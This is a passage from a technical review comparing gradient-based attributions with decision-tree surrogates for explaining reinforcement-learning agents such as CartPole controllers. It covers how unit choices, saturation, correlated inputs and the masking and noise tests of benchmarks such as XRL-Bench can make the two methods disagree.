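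They argue that whether this is a distortion depends on the purpose. Floor area and number of rooms, for example, carry much of the same information about house prices. Someone who wants to know what each contributes on its own should discount both, while someone who only wants useful predictors should not. For an agent, the tree's choice of $x_3$ correctly identifies the reading that would let us predict the next push, but not the sensor the controller depends on.

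The policy is idealised in one respect, because ordinary training would rarely leave the weights on $x_3$ at exactly zero. If two inputs are always equal during training, each step of gradient descent changes their first-layer weights by the same amount. The difference between those weights therefore keeps its random initial value, unless training also shrinks all the weights. A real network would probably use both inputs, in proportions set partly by chance, and its gradients would correctly reflect those proportions.

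Researchers sometimes add a redundant input on purpose. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a network that balances a pole by applying a continuously variable force. A plain tree has trouble with the diagonal boundary in the plane of angle and angular velocity, so they gave it an extra input, "pole urgency", which is the angle plus a multiple of the angular velocity. With this input, a tree of depth seven kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes.

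Adding pole urgency as an input to the tree works well for control but complicates the ranking. The network never received pole urgency, so it has no gradient for that input. Any importance the tree assigns to urgency belongs to the angle and the angular velocity, and someone has to decide how to divide it between them before comparing the tree with the network.

### Units and origins

The conflict can also arise when nothing saturates and no inputs are correlated. Suppose

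$$f = p + 5\theta$$

where the cart's position $p$ is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and the pole's angle $\theta$ evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 radians.

| Method | Position | Angle in radians | Angle in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 5 | 0.087 |
| Input × gradient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of the best single split | 87.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The plain gradient ranks the angle first if the sensor reports radians and the position first if it reports degrees. A degree is a much smaller change than a radian, so the output changes less per degree. Input × gradient ranks the position first in either unit, because converting the angle to degrees multiplies its value by 57.3 and divides its gradient by the same number.

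The tree's ranking doesn't depend on the unit either, since a threshold of 0.1 radians and one of 5.73 degrees divide the states identically. The first split is on position and reduces impurity by 0.281, compared with 0.031 for the best split on angle. The total impurity is 0.5, so position gets at least 56% of the importance however the tree continues.

CartPole rules from *ReShap* show how much the unit can matter. In one experiment, linear surrogates for three agents pushed left or right according to a weighted sum of the four features. For the DQN agent, the sizes of the weights were:

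| Feature | Pole measured in radians | Pole measured in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pole angle | 1.09 | 0.019 |
| Pole angular velocity | 1.00 | 0.017 |
| Cart velocity | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cart position | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weights are the gradients of this rule. Both pole features rank above both cart features in radians and below them in degrees. The same happens with the rules for the other two agents, even though every rule chooses the same actions in either unit.

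One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the feature's standard deviation, which gives the change in output for a typical change in the feature. In the policy above, the result is 1.15 for position and 0.58 for angle, whatever the unit. Taking gradients with respect to inputs already rescaled to the same spread has the same effect. The compressed-air study, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, averages plain gradients and finds that pressure and the short-term forecast typically dominate. With plain gradients, ranking such different quantities makes sense only if the inputs share a common scale.

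Input × gradient still depends on the choice of origin, but the tree's ranking does not. Suppose the sensor measures the pole's angle from the horizontal instead of the vertical. An upright pole now reads 1.57 radians, and the same policy is

$$f = p + 5(\phi - 1.57)$$

where $\phi$ is the new reading. The derivative is still 5, but the input averages 1.57 in size instead of 0.1. Input × gradient for the angle jumps from 0.5 to about 7.9, and the angle moves from last place to first. The tree only moves its thresholds on the angle up by 1.57, so its importances don't change.

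### Explaining different outputs

Each comparison so far used the same quantity $f$ for both methods. Published comparisons are often less careful. Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same numerical output and the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat missing features.
3. Measure the approximation error in each method by running it again with more computation.
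4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything in the first three steps matches.

They argue that if the methods compute different quantities, "it would be strange if they agreed". By this standard, a gradient and an impurity importance could never substantively disagree, since a tree's importance has no baseline. That seems too strict for someone choosing which sensor to keep, because both rankings are meant to inform that choice. Different quantities can also agree, as Stieger's LunarLander rankings did with a correlation of 0.79, probably because some features matter in nearly every sense. The protocol is still a good way to find mismatches that have nothing to do with the agent.

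The most common mismatch is probably in the first step. Trees usually copy the agent's actions, while gradient methods often explain the Q-value of one action, including the part that all actions share. *Compositional Q-learning for electrolyte repletion with imbalanced patient sub-populations* (2021) gives an example from a modified CartPole. It trained one Q-function for two versions of the task, one of which had a constant force pushing the cart to the left. The Q-function took the action as an input, alongside the usual four features. Of these five inputs, cart position had the highest SHAP values and the action had the lowest.

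The paper attributes cart position's high score to the constant force. That is plausible, since position's SHAP values were much larger in the version with the force. But position also came first in the version without it, so the force may not fully explain the score. The action's low score suggests another explanation. If changing the action hardly changes the Q-value, the SHAP values mostly describe how good the situation is, whichever way the agent pushes. Cart position could then be the best predictor of the Q-value without being the main influence on the agent's choice, and a tree fitted to the same agent's actions could well rank it lower.

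### Sampling and averaging over states

Even two calculations of the same kind can conflict if they use different states. In the earlier example, $f = p + 5\theta$, if a skilled agent keeps the cart within 0.2 of the centre, input × gradient for position falls from 1 to 0.1, while the angle stays at 0.5 and ranks first. The tree's ranking also reverses, with a split on the angle predicting 95% of the actions and a split on position predicting 55%. An analyst who sampled states from the whole track for one method and from the agent's own episodes for the other would therefore find a conflict, even though the policy is the same and the two methods agree whenever they use the same states.

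Al-Tamari and Kadour's method, like VIPER, trains trees on states outside the network's ordinary play. It collects more states from the start of each episode, and adds noise to the network's actions so that the data will include recoveries from near-failures. This should make the tree safer, but it can also shift the tree's importances.

*CDT* avoided this problem by training soft decision trees (trees whose splits are gradual) to imitate a hand-written tree whose own importances could be calculated, then scoring the original and the copies on the same recorded episode.

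Averaging scores can give a different ranking from averaging ranks, even when the states and the individual scores are the same. Suppose the angle has an attribution of 1 in every state. Cart position has an attribution of 20 near the ends of the track, where the agent spends 10% of its time, and zero elsewhere. Position has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but the angle has the better average rank because it ranks first in 90% of states. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tests scores for single predictions separately from rankings built by combining ranks.

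In this example, a tree would probably rank the angle first too. The actions it learns from are recorded only as "left" or "right", which doesn't show whether the output moved by 2 or by 20. A feature that moves the output a long way in a few states can therefore rank high by average gradient and low in a tree.

### A surrogate that is a different function

In the power-grid study, the same permutation test gave different top features for a network and for the tree that copied it. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* reports that the tree chose the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, and one of its three most probable actions in 99.9%. The tree also controlled the grid better, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

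The two models differ partly because of how the researchers built the training data. They kept only states in which at least one power line was above 85% of its capacity, and they sampled three actions per state from the network's probabilities. Two actions, each rearranging the connections at one substation, made up a large share of the data. The tree therefore mainly had to learn when to use each of them, and checking one busbar connection was enough in most cases. A single leaf, which predicts one of these actions, held 89.6% of the data. Impurity importance gave similar results for the tree, with connection settings making up 14 of its top 20 features and line loads only two. Because two different measures give similar results for the tree, the tree itself is the more likely source of the conflict.

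A larger study of supervised models suggests that such conflicts are common even when predictions match. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model (three types of boosted trees, random forests and logistic regression) on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP values in pairs, using only cases where all five predicted the same class. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features.

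The figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because swapping the third and fourth features is enough to count as a disagreement. Only 8.0% of comparisons had no top-three feature in common. But some differences were not trivial. On data about people's incomes, boosted trees usually ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest.

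"Equal predictions" also means only that the models predicted the same class in the cases compared, which were 68.3% of the test cases on average. They could have had different probabilities in those cases and different predictions elsewhere. The models being compared therefore do not compute the same function.

A separate test included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
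|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Network and tree-based model | 0.509 | 48.8% |

On average, a network and a tree-based model agreed only slightly less than two networks did. Thackshanaramana concludes that a model's family determines its explanation, but the evidence for networks fits that conclusion poorly, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges the result for pairs of networks as a limitation. Much of the disagreement seems to come from training two models separately. These trees also learned from the original data, so a tree trained to copy a particular network might agree with it more closely.

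The paper's strongest evidence for the role of model family is a test in which pairs of boosted-tree models with different random seeds always had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while boosted trees and logistic regression averaged 0.369. But the perfect correlation suggests that changing the seed had no effect on the boosted trees. If so, the test compared each model with itself and could not show how much disagreement comes from ordinary variation in training.

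Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap between families persists with unlimited data if the features interact. The theorem excludes pairs of families that can approximate the same functions. Networks and trees of unlimited size can both approximate practically any function, so they seem to be excluded, although the paper applies the result to networks anyway. This suggests that a tree surrogate's gap comes from its limited size and from the states and outputs it learned from. A depth limit of five can produce a large gap, but the researcher can change that limit.

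### Can any ranking survive retraining?

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have three desirable properties at once. They define the properties as follows:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
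- **Complete:** the ranking decides the order of every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof assumes one condition, the *Rashomon property*, which means that for two correlated features, training can produce one model in which the first feature matters more and another in which the second does. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore contradicts one of the models and can't be faithful. The proof has been checked by computer.

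Caraker and colleagues then argue that the condition is practically unavoidable when the two features are interchangeable (swapping them would leave the prediction problem the same) and the training procedure is random, with no built-in preference between them. They also assume that a model almost never gives the two features exactly equal importance, which they justify only informally. Rankings changed with retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

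If the agent's network is fixed, the result does not apply, because there is only one model and stability places no limit on its ranking. A gradient can then rank the network's inputs faithfully and, apart from ties, completely. In the duplicate-sensor policy, it correctly ranks $x_1$ above $x_3$, even though the two are perfectly correlated.

The result does apply if someone refits the tree surrogate and the software breaks ties at random. Some trees then give all the importance to $x_1$ and others give it all to $x_3$, so no single complete ranking is faithful to every tree. If the software always picks the first tied column instead, every tree gives the same ranking, but that ranking is wrong about the network if $x_3$ comes first in the data.

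The ranking also depends on the type of surrogate. A single tree may give one of two correlated features all the credit, while a random forest tends to share the credit between them as it gains more trees. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive a formula in which the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of an equally useful feature, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a predicted ratio of 5.3. When they counted splits in actual models, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, so the formula overstates the problem for common settings.

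Retrained agents are a harder case. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importances over many independently trained models, which gives a stable ranking but ties interchangeable features. Stieger's pooled rankings resemble this remedy and share its drawback, since the pooled order may not be faithful to any one agent. The argument that conflict is unavoidable does not apply to cart position and pole angle, because swapping them would change the task's physics. Individual CartPole agents could still rank these two features in opposite orders, but only the agents' separate rankings would show that.

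This theorem also can't explain conflicts between gradients and trees in general, because it concerns several models scored in one way. The saturation and units policies each have uncorrelated inputs and a single fixed function, yet the gradient and the tree still rank those inputs differently.

### Which causes could explain CartPole?

The gradient method ranked cart position first and pole angle last for Stieger's CartPole agents, and units alone do not explain this order. If the calculation used plain gradients, measuring the angle in radians would tend to raise its rank.

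Input × gradient would favour position more. Under the DQN rule from *ReShap*, position contributes more than angle once the cart's distance from the centre exceeds about 2.2 times the angle in radians. When the pole is tilted by 2 degrees, that distance is only 0.08, or 3% of the way to the edge. But then the tree should also favour position, as it did for the policy $f = p + 5\theta$, so something else would have to explain why the tree ranks position last.

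The rankings may conflict because the two methods explained different outputs. The trees copied actions, while the gradients may have explained Q-values or logits that include a part shared by both actions. The modified CartPole study, in which position ranked first and the action last, shows that this can happen. It doesn't always happen, since pole angle ranked first and cart position third in the tree that Liu and colleagues fitted to a DQN agent's Q-values.

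Saturation could also explain the pattern. If the networks' outputs change sharply with the pole's angle near upright and level off at larger angles, the angle could decide many actions and still have a small average gradient. This explanation is less convincing for angular velocity, which ranked second by gradient and first in the tree. Comparing plain and integrated gradients on the same agents would test whether saturation is responsible.

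Correlations between inputs could explain why the trees make little use of cart position. To bring the cart back to the centre, an agent first has to tilt the pole in that direction, so the pole's angle and the cart's velocity may carry information about where the cart is. The trees could then predict many pushes without splitting on position. They probably also mispredicted some of the network's actions, and cart position may matter more in those states.

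None of these explanations has been tested on the agents. A useful first step would be to calculate, for each agent separately, the gradient of the difference between the outputs for its two actions, using the same states as the tree and multiplying each gradient by the feature's standard deviation. If cart position then fell to last place, the conflict would have come from the choice of output, the units, the states or the pooling of agents. If position stayed first, the main remaining explanations would be saturation, correlated inputs and errors in the surrogate.

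## Which ranking do masking and perturbation tests favour?

Another way to compare two conflicting rankings is to alter the network's inputs and measure how much its output changes. If a ranking is good, altering its top-ranked features should change the output a lot, and altering its bottom-ranked ones should change it little. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both checks as common practice for agents, but with the effect measured on the agent's performance. Measuring the output change is easier because it requires only the network and a set of recorded states.

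### How XRL-Bench scores an explanation

The main evidence comes from XRL-Bench, the benchmark that Xiong and colleagues built at the games company NetEase. It covers four games with named state features, and two Atari games that agents play from images. The four with named features are:

| Game | State features | Actions | Recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 125,228 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 219,392 |
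| Flappy Bird | 12 | 2 | 129,248 |
| Dunk City Dynasty (online basketball) | 520 | 52 | 18,889 |

The benchmark compares seven explanation methods on these games. Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP use the network's internal computations, and Xiong and colleagues count all three as gradient methods. SARFA and perturbation saliency alter parts of the state and measure how the agent's outputs change. TabularLIME is a version of LIME for named features.

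XRL-Bench introduces the seventh method, TabularSHAP, which is the only tree surrogate. It trains boosted trees to predict the agent's actions from the recorded states, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. TreeSHAP then scores the features in each state. XRL-Bench therefore tests SHAP values from a large ensemble, not the single-tree impurity importances that Stieger used.

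Four measures score how well each method's ranking fits the agent:

- **AIM** sets the top-ranked features to zero and measures how often the agent's action stays the same. Lower is better.
- **AUM** does the same with the bottom-ranked features. Higher is better.
- **PGI** adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and measures the average change in the agent's output for the chosen action. Higher is better.
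- **PGU** adds the noise to the bottom-ranked features. Lower is better.

Each measure combines the results for every possible number of altered features. A fifth measure, RIS, tests stability by dividing the relative change in a method's scores by the relative change in the state. It takes the largest result among nearby states, so lower is better.

### Zeroing and noise pick different winners

On CartPole, the two kinds of test give opposite results:

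| Method | AIM (low) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) | RIS (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.134 | 0.960 | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | 0.311 | 13.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | 0.655 | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
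| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |

TabularSHAP is clearly best when the test sets features to zero. But noise on the features it ranked low moved the output more (0.522) than noise on the features it ranked high (0.452). With a random ranking the two effects would be about equal, so TabularSHAP did slightly worse than chance on this test. For integrated gradients, noise on the high-ranked features had about twice the effect of noise on the low-ranked ones.

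The other games give a less tidy picture. In each cell below, TabularSHAP's score comes first and the score for integrated gradients second:

| Game | AIM (low) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.116 / 0.203 | 0.693 / 0.618 | 5.258 / 5.930 | 4.895 / 4.375 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.331 / 0.609 | 0.566 / 0.511 | 3.019 / 3.104 | 1.685 / 1.738 |
| Basketball | 0.214 / 0.323 | 0.894 / 0.522 | 0.905 / 0.808 | 0.662 / 0.688 |

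With CartPole included, TabularSHAP beats integrated gradients in all eight zeroing tests, while integrated gradients beat TabularSHAP in only five of the eight noise tests. Among all seven methods, TabularSHAP scores best in seven of the eight zeroing tests. In the noise tests, TabularLIME scores best in four, the gradient methods in three and TabularSHAP in one.

The stability scores don't show which ranking is better. TabularSHAP was the most stable method in basketball, DeepSHAP in LunarLander and Flappy Bird, and integrated gradients in CartPole. A method could also be perfectly stable by giving every state the same scores, even if those scores had nothing to do with the agent.

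### Why the type of change matters

If the noise $\delta$ is small enough, the change in the output is approximately

$$f(x + \delta) - f(x) \approx \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

If every feature gets equal noise, the features with the largest derivatives move the output most, so the noise test measures almost the same thing as the plain gradient. Setting a feature to zero is usually a much larger change and can move the state across a threshold, which is where a tree places its splits.

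The saturated policy from the previous section, $f = 4\,\mathrm{clip}(10x_1, -1, 1) + x_2$, shows how much the two tests can disagree. The feature $x_1$ is always 0.5 or −0.5 and alone determines the action, but $f$ is flat in $x_1$ at both values.

| Test | Altering $x_1$ | Altering $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero: actions that change | 50% | 0% |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.1: average change in $f$ | 0.00003 | 0.08 |

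Zeroing supports the tree, which ranked $x_1$ first, and noise supports the plain gradient, which ranked $x_2$ first. Both results are correct, because at those values of $x_1$ the network is insensitive to small errors in the first sensor but would act differently if that sensor read zero.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) develops this point into a general theory. Han and colleagues show that eight common methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and LIME, all approximate the network with a linear function near the state being explained. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they measure error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation approximates the network well over one set of inputs, there is always another set on which its error is at least as large as the gap between the network and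 the best simple model. The proof constructs that second set from an input chosen to make the explanation fail, so it doesn't show that explanations will fail on inputs anyone cares about.

Their experiments suggest that it often does. They explained 100 predictions from networks trained on data about countries' life expectancy (20 features) and home-equity credit (24 features), then altered the features that each method ranked high or low. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the features were altered with noise. When the features were set to zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, input × gradient, integrated gradients and *occlusion*, which scores a feature by how much the output changes when the feature is removed.

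Integrated gradients therefore suit zeroing, because they follow a path from a baseline, usually zero, to the actual state. In XRL-Bench, they came second to TabularSHAP on both zeroing measures in CartPole. But their success with noise needs another explanation, because XRL-Bench did not include the plain gradient, the method that the argument from derivatives fits best.

### The two tests also watch different outputs

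The tests in XRL-Bench differ in which output they measure as well as in how they change the input. AIM and AUM measure whether the agent's *action* changes, and TabularSHAP's trees learned to predict that action. PGI and PGU measure how far the *value of the chosen action* moves, which gradient methods usually explain. Each family of methods did better on the output it was built to explain, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from the difference between zeroing and noise.

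The earlier example, in which the cart's position raises both Q-values equally, shows how much the choice of output to measure could matter. There, noise on the position changes the Q-value of a right push more than the same noise on the angle does. PGI measured on that Q-value would therefore be high for a method that ranked position first, although position never affects the choice of action, and low for one that correctly ranked the angle first as the reason for that choice.

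SARFA, which filters out effects shared by all actions, had the same reversed result as TabularSHAP in CartPole. Xiong and colleagues suggest that SARFA and perturbation saliency did poorly with noise because they consider all actions, while PGI and PGU consider only one. But this mismatch can't fully explain SARFA's poor results, because it also did badly on the two measures that concern actions.

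Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, trained DQN agents on four Atari games and mapped which pixels mattered in each image. To test a map, they covered the whole image with either black or random values, then uncovered the pixels in the map's order of importance. A good map would restore the agent's output quickly. They separately varied which output they measured, using either the Q-value of the chosen action or its *advantage*, meaning its Q-value minus the average over all actions.

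Some of their results for Pac-Man were as follows (higher is better):

| Method that made the map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with gray squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred circles | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
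| Random order of pixels | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

With the most suitable settings, occlusion was better for the Q-value and SARFA for the advantage. Changing occlusion's squares from black to gray moved it from far above the random order to below it on one test, and had the opposite effect on another. The SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at never marked the score display in Pac-Man, but maps from the other methods often did. The score indicates how the game is going, but an agent doesn't need it to choose a move.

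The study tested no gradient method and no tree surrogate, so it doesn't show which of the two these tests would favour. Black and gray squares have no direct equivalent for sensor readings. But the difference between explaining a value and explaining a choice doesn't depend on images, and Huber and colleagues expect it to apply to agents with other kinds of input and a fixed list of actions.

### Did the benchmark test the network or its copy?

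The benchmark seems to have altered the inputs of the trained agent and measured the agent's output, rather than doing this with TabularSHAP's boosted trees. Testing the trees would have given TabularSHAP an unfair advantage. In Xiong and colleagues' published code listings, the evaluator receives the game environment, the states, the actions and the feature scores, but not the trees. The environment object can load the trained agent, and the paper defines the function in its noise formulas as the "underlying model".

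The trees were built with no information about the network except its recorded actions, yet they picked out features whose removal changed the network's own actions. This is much better evidence for their ranking than surrogate fidelity. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which high fidelity was misleading because explanation methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

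A test on the network can also reveal errors that fidelity does not. In the duplicate-sensor policy, the tree may give all the importance to $x_3$, which the network ignores. Zeroing $x_3$ in the network's input would not change its output, so the tree's ranking would fail the test.

TabularSHAP has had some practical success too. Bots in NetEase's combat game *Naraka: Bladepoint* were attacking twice before using a special skill, where an expert would attack once. At the second attack, TabularSHAP put most of the weight on an input showing that the skill was unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error that made the game treat the bot as airborne. After they fixed it, the bots learned the expert's sequence. This was an easy case for a surrogate, though, because no network could have used a skill that the game had disabled.

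### When zero is an ordinary reading

Setting a feature to zero, like using a zero baseline, can give the agent an ordinary reading instead of removing the feature's information. If a good CartPole agent keeps the cart near the centre, its position is already close to zero and masking it changes little. Position would then look unimportant even if the network would react strongly to a cart near the edge. Masking LunarLander's leg-contact signals has no effect while the craft is in the air, because they are already zero.

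Integrated gradients with a zero baseline have the same blind spot, so this test can't reveal it. The choice of origin can also change the test's ranking. For the policy $f = p + 5\theta$ from the previous section, zeroing the position changes 37.5% of actions and zeroing the angle changes 12.5%. If the sensor instead measures the angle from the horizontal, a zero reading means the pole is lying flat. Zeroing the angle then makes the policy always push left, which changes 50% of actions, so the angle appears to matter more than the position.

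Adding noise avoids this problem, but the results depend on the features' units, as they do with the plain gradient. Xiong and colleagues say only that they added a small amount of Gaussian noise. If they added the same amount to each raw CartPole feature, the pole's angle received about 11 times as much noise as the cart's position, relative to the limits at which an episode ends. Scaling the noise by each feature's standard deviation is again the remedy.

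Masking with zeros is also a problem for categorical inputs. The basketball agent's 520 inputs include the identity of each player. If the game codes players as numbers, replacing a player's code with zero produces either a different player's code or one that never appeared in the network's training.

### States that never occur

Masking can also create impossible states. For example, zeroing only the vertical position of a falling lander puts it at ground level, still dropping fast, with neither leg touching the ground. The network never trained on such a state, so its response could be nearly arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give this as one reason for not explaining agents with LIME, which randomly changes the input.

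Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to methods that perturb an agent's input in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. Their method learns which pixels to keep, but it still has to replace the others. Of the several replacements they tried, the game's background worked best. A background is a natural choice for an image because it shows a place with no object in it, but a velocity sensor has no equivalent reading.

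According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model has trained on inputs changed in that way. By this standard, XRL-Bench's zeroing tests provide little evidence about faithfulness, since nothing in the XRL-Bench paper suggests that the agents trained with masked features.

The requirement seems too strict for the dispute between gradients and trees. In the duplicate-sensor policy, $x_1$ and $x_3$ are equal in every state the agent visits. To find out from the network's output which one it uses, we have to change one and leave the other alone, which always creates a state the agent never visits. The requirement would therefore exclude the test that reveals the tree's error. That test would show which sensor the network uses, which would matter in practice if one failed, but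 not how the agent behaves while both work.

In CartPole the problem is fairly mild. A state with the cart at the centre and the other three readings unchanged is physically possible, and probably close to states the agent has visited. The basketball results are more doubtful because they involve hundreds of related inputs.

### Two ways to rank, and only the better one reported

Many attribution methods give some features negative scores, and it is unclear whether a large negative score should count as important. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features by both the absolute value of the score and the signed score, ran every test with both rankings, and reported the better result.

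Ranking features by size or by signed score can give very different results. Suppose an agent pushes right because three features contribute +3, −2 and +1 to $f$. The top two by size are +3 and −2, and removing them leaves +1, so the agent still pushes right. The top two by signed score are +3 and +1, and removing them leaves −2, so the push reverses. Signed ranking therefore helps a method on AIM because it removes the features that favour the action and leaves those that count against it. This may explain why TabularSHAP's AIM fell to 0.134 in a game with two actions, where random guessing would match the agent about half the time.

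SARFA and perturbation saliency give only positive scores, so the two rankings are identical for them. The XRL-Bench results are also limited evidence about global importance, because XRL-Bench ranked features separately for each state. Impurity importances and averages of absolute gradients have no signs and give one ranking for all states.

In CartPole, however, noise on TabularSHAP's low-ranked features must have had a greater effect than noise on its high-ranked features, whichever ranking is used. Its reported PGI is the higher of two figures and its reported PGU is the lower of two, but PGU is still larger.

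The team that designed the benchmark also proposed the method that won most of the zeroing tests. The other methods ran with their default settings, which may not suit these agents. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings for their five methods and found that a single setting could determine whether a method did well. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results in the noise tests to the uncertainty that perturbations introduce, but they treat the gradient methods' good results on the same tests as a sign of quality. None of this makes the figures wrong, but they describe one trained agent per game, without error ranges, and some margins are tiny. In basketball, for example, TabularSHAP's AIM was 0.214 and TabularLIME's was 0.215.

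Other evaluations have compared whole families of methods, with conflicting results. Xiong and colleagues concluded from their two image games that gradient methods are more faithful than perturbation methods. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on Atari games when they used attributions to reconstruct which action the agent would take. Outside reinforcement learning, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) tested methods on practical tasks such as finding spurious features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all its experiments, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

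### Randomising the network's weights

A different kind of test alters the network instead of its inputs. If an explanation reflects what the network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced these tests, called *sanity checks*, for image classifiers in 2018. Huber and colleagues applied them to their Atari agents, randomising the weights one layer at a time from the output layer back. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals for 1,000 states per game.

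Most of the methods passed. Noise Sensitivity, the image version of perturbation saliency, did not, as its maps changed little when the output layer was randomised. This is a serious failure because the output layer turns the network's internal signals into Q-values. The method failed because its formula adds up the changes in all the Q-values. When Huber and colleagues changed it to measure only the chosen action's Q-value, the maps depended much more on the weights. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference.

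LIME seemed to fail on one of the three similarity measures, but probably only because that measure responds to the edges of image patches. LIME divides each image into the same patches whatever the weights are.

Huber and colleagues use these checks only to identify methods that don't work at all, not to rank the rest. The checks are even less informative for tree surrogates. Without refitting, the tree's importances stay the same after the network is randomised, which shows only that the tree is a separate model. If the tree is refitted, it will probably have different splits and pass, because the randomised network chooses different actions. But passing doesn't show that the tree relies on the same inputs as the network. In the duplicate-sensor policy, randomising the weight on $x_1$ could reverse every action, and the new tree could still give all its importance to $x_3$.

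A failure would be more informative. If trees fitted to several randomised networks all gave much the same feature ranking as the original tree, the ranking would probably reflect the data, for instance through a bias toward features with many possible thresholds. Gradient scores could fail similarly. Input × gradient multiplies the gradient by the input, so a feature with large values may rank high whatever the weights are.

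When checking a surrogate, the new tree should learn from the original states, labelled with the randomised network's actions. If the randomised agent generated its own states, it would soon drop the pole or crash the lander, and the ranking could change simply because the states had changed. The randomised network must also choose more than one action, because a tree fitted to a constant action has no splits to score. With only four features, one randomisation isn't enough, because two unrelated rankings match by chance one time in 24.

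### Benchmarks since 2024

No later benchmark seems to have repeated XRL-Bench's comparison with better masking or a wider choice of surrogates. A September 2025 copy of Xiong and colleagues' online leaderboard gives the same scores as the paper for basketball, LunarLander and Breakout. *ReShap*, from November 2026, measures its surrogates' fidelity and return but doesn't test whether the attributions correctly describe the network.

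Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use a more targeted test in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They trained three agents with different goals in Crafter, an open-world survival game, and had a language model write explanations of the agents' decisions. They score each explanation by having another language model derive five predictions from it about what the agent would do in edited states, then running the agent to see which come true. For example, if the explanation is that the agent made a pickaxe to mine iron, one can remove the iron and see whether the agent does something else.

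Across 41 scenarios, a method that tested its own claims on the agent before answering scored 0.46, while explanations from existing approaches scored at most 0.20. Kim and colleagues treat SHAP as a noisy source that can suggest a claim but can't confirm it. They didn't compare gradients with tree surrogates, but either ranking could supply claims to test this way. An edit chosen to suit the claim is also easier to interpret than setting a feature to zero.

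All these tests infer what a network depends on from its responses, because nobody knows the true answer in advance. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose testing explanation methods on a fully understood system. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software so that gradients can flow through it, and their versions match a standard emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. Researchers could then check an attribution, such as which byte of memory affects a pixel, against the machine's known workings. However, the console is a fixed program, not a trained agent, and many of its gradients come from smooth approximations to on–off operations, so a method that works there might still fail on a policy network. Maier and colleagues have shown that gradient methods can run on the system but have not yet used it to rank any methods.

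## Which inputs affect the agent's behaviour and return over a whole episode?

The masking and noise tests change one recorded state at a time and measure the network's next output. They don't play out the rest of the episode, so they can't show how much the return depends on an input. Changing most actions may do no harm while changing a few affects the outcome of the whole episode, and every action alters the states that follow.

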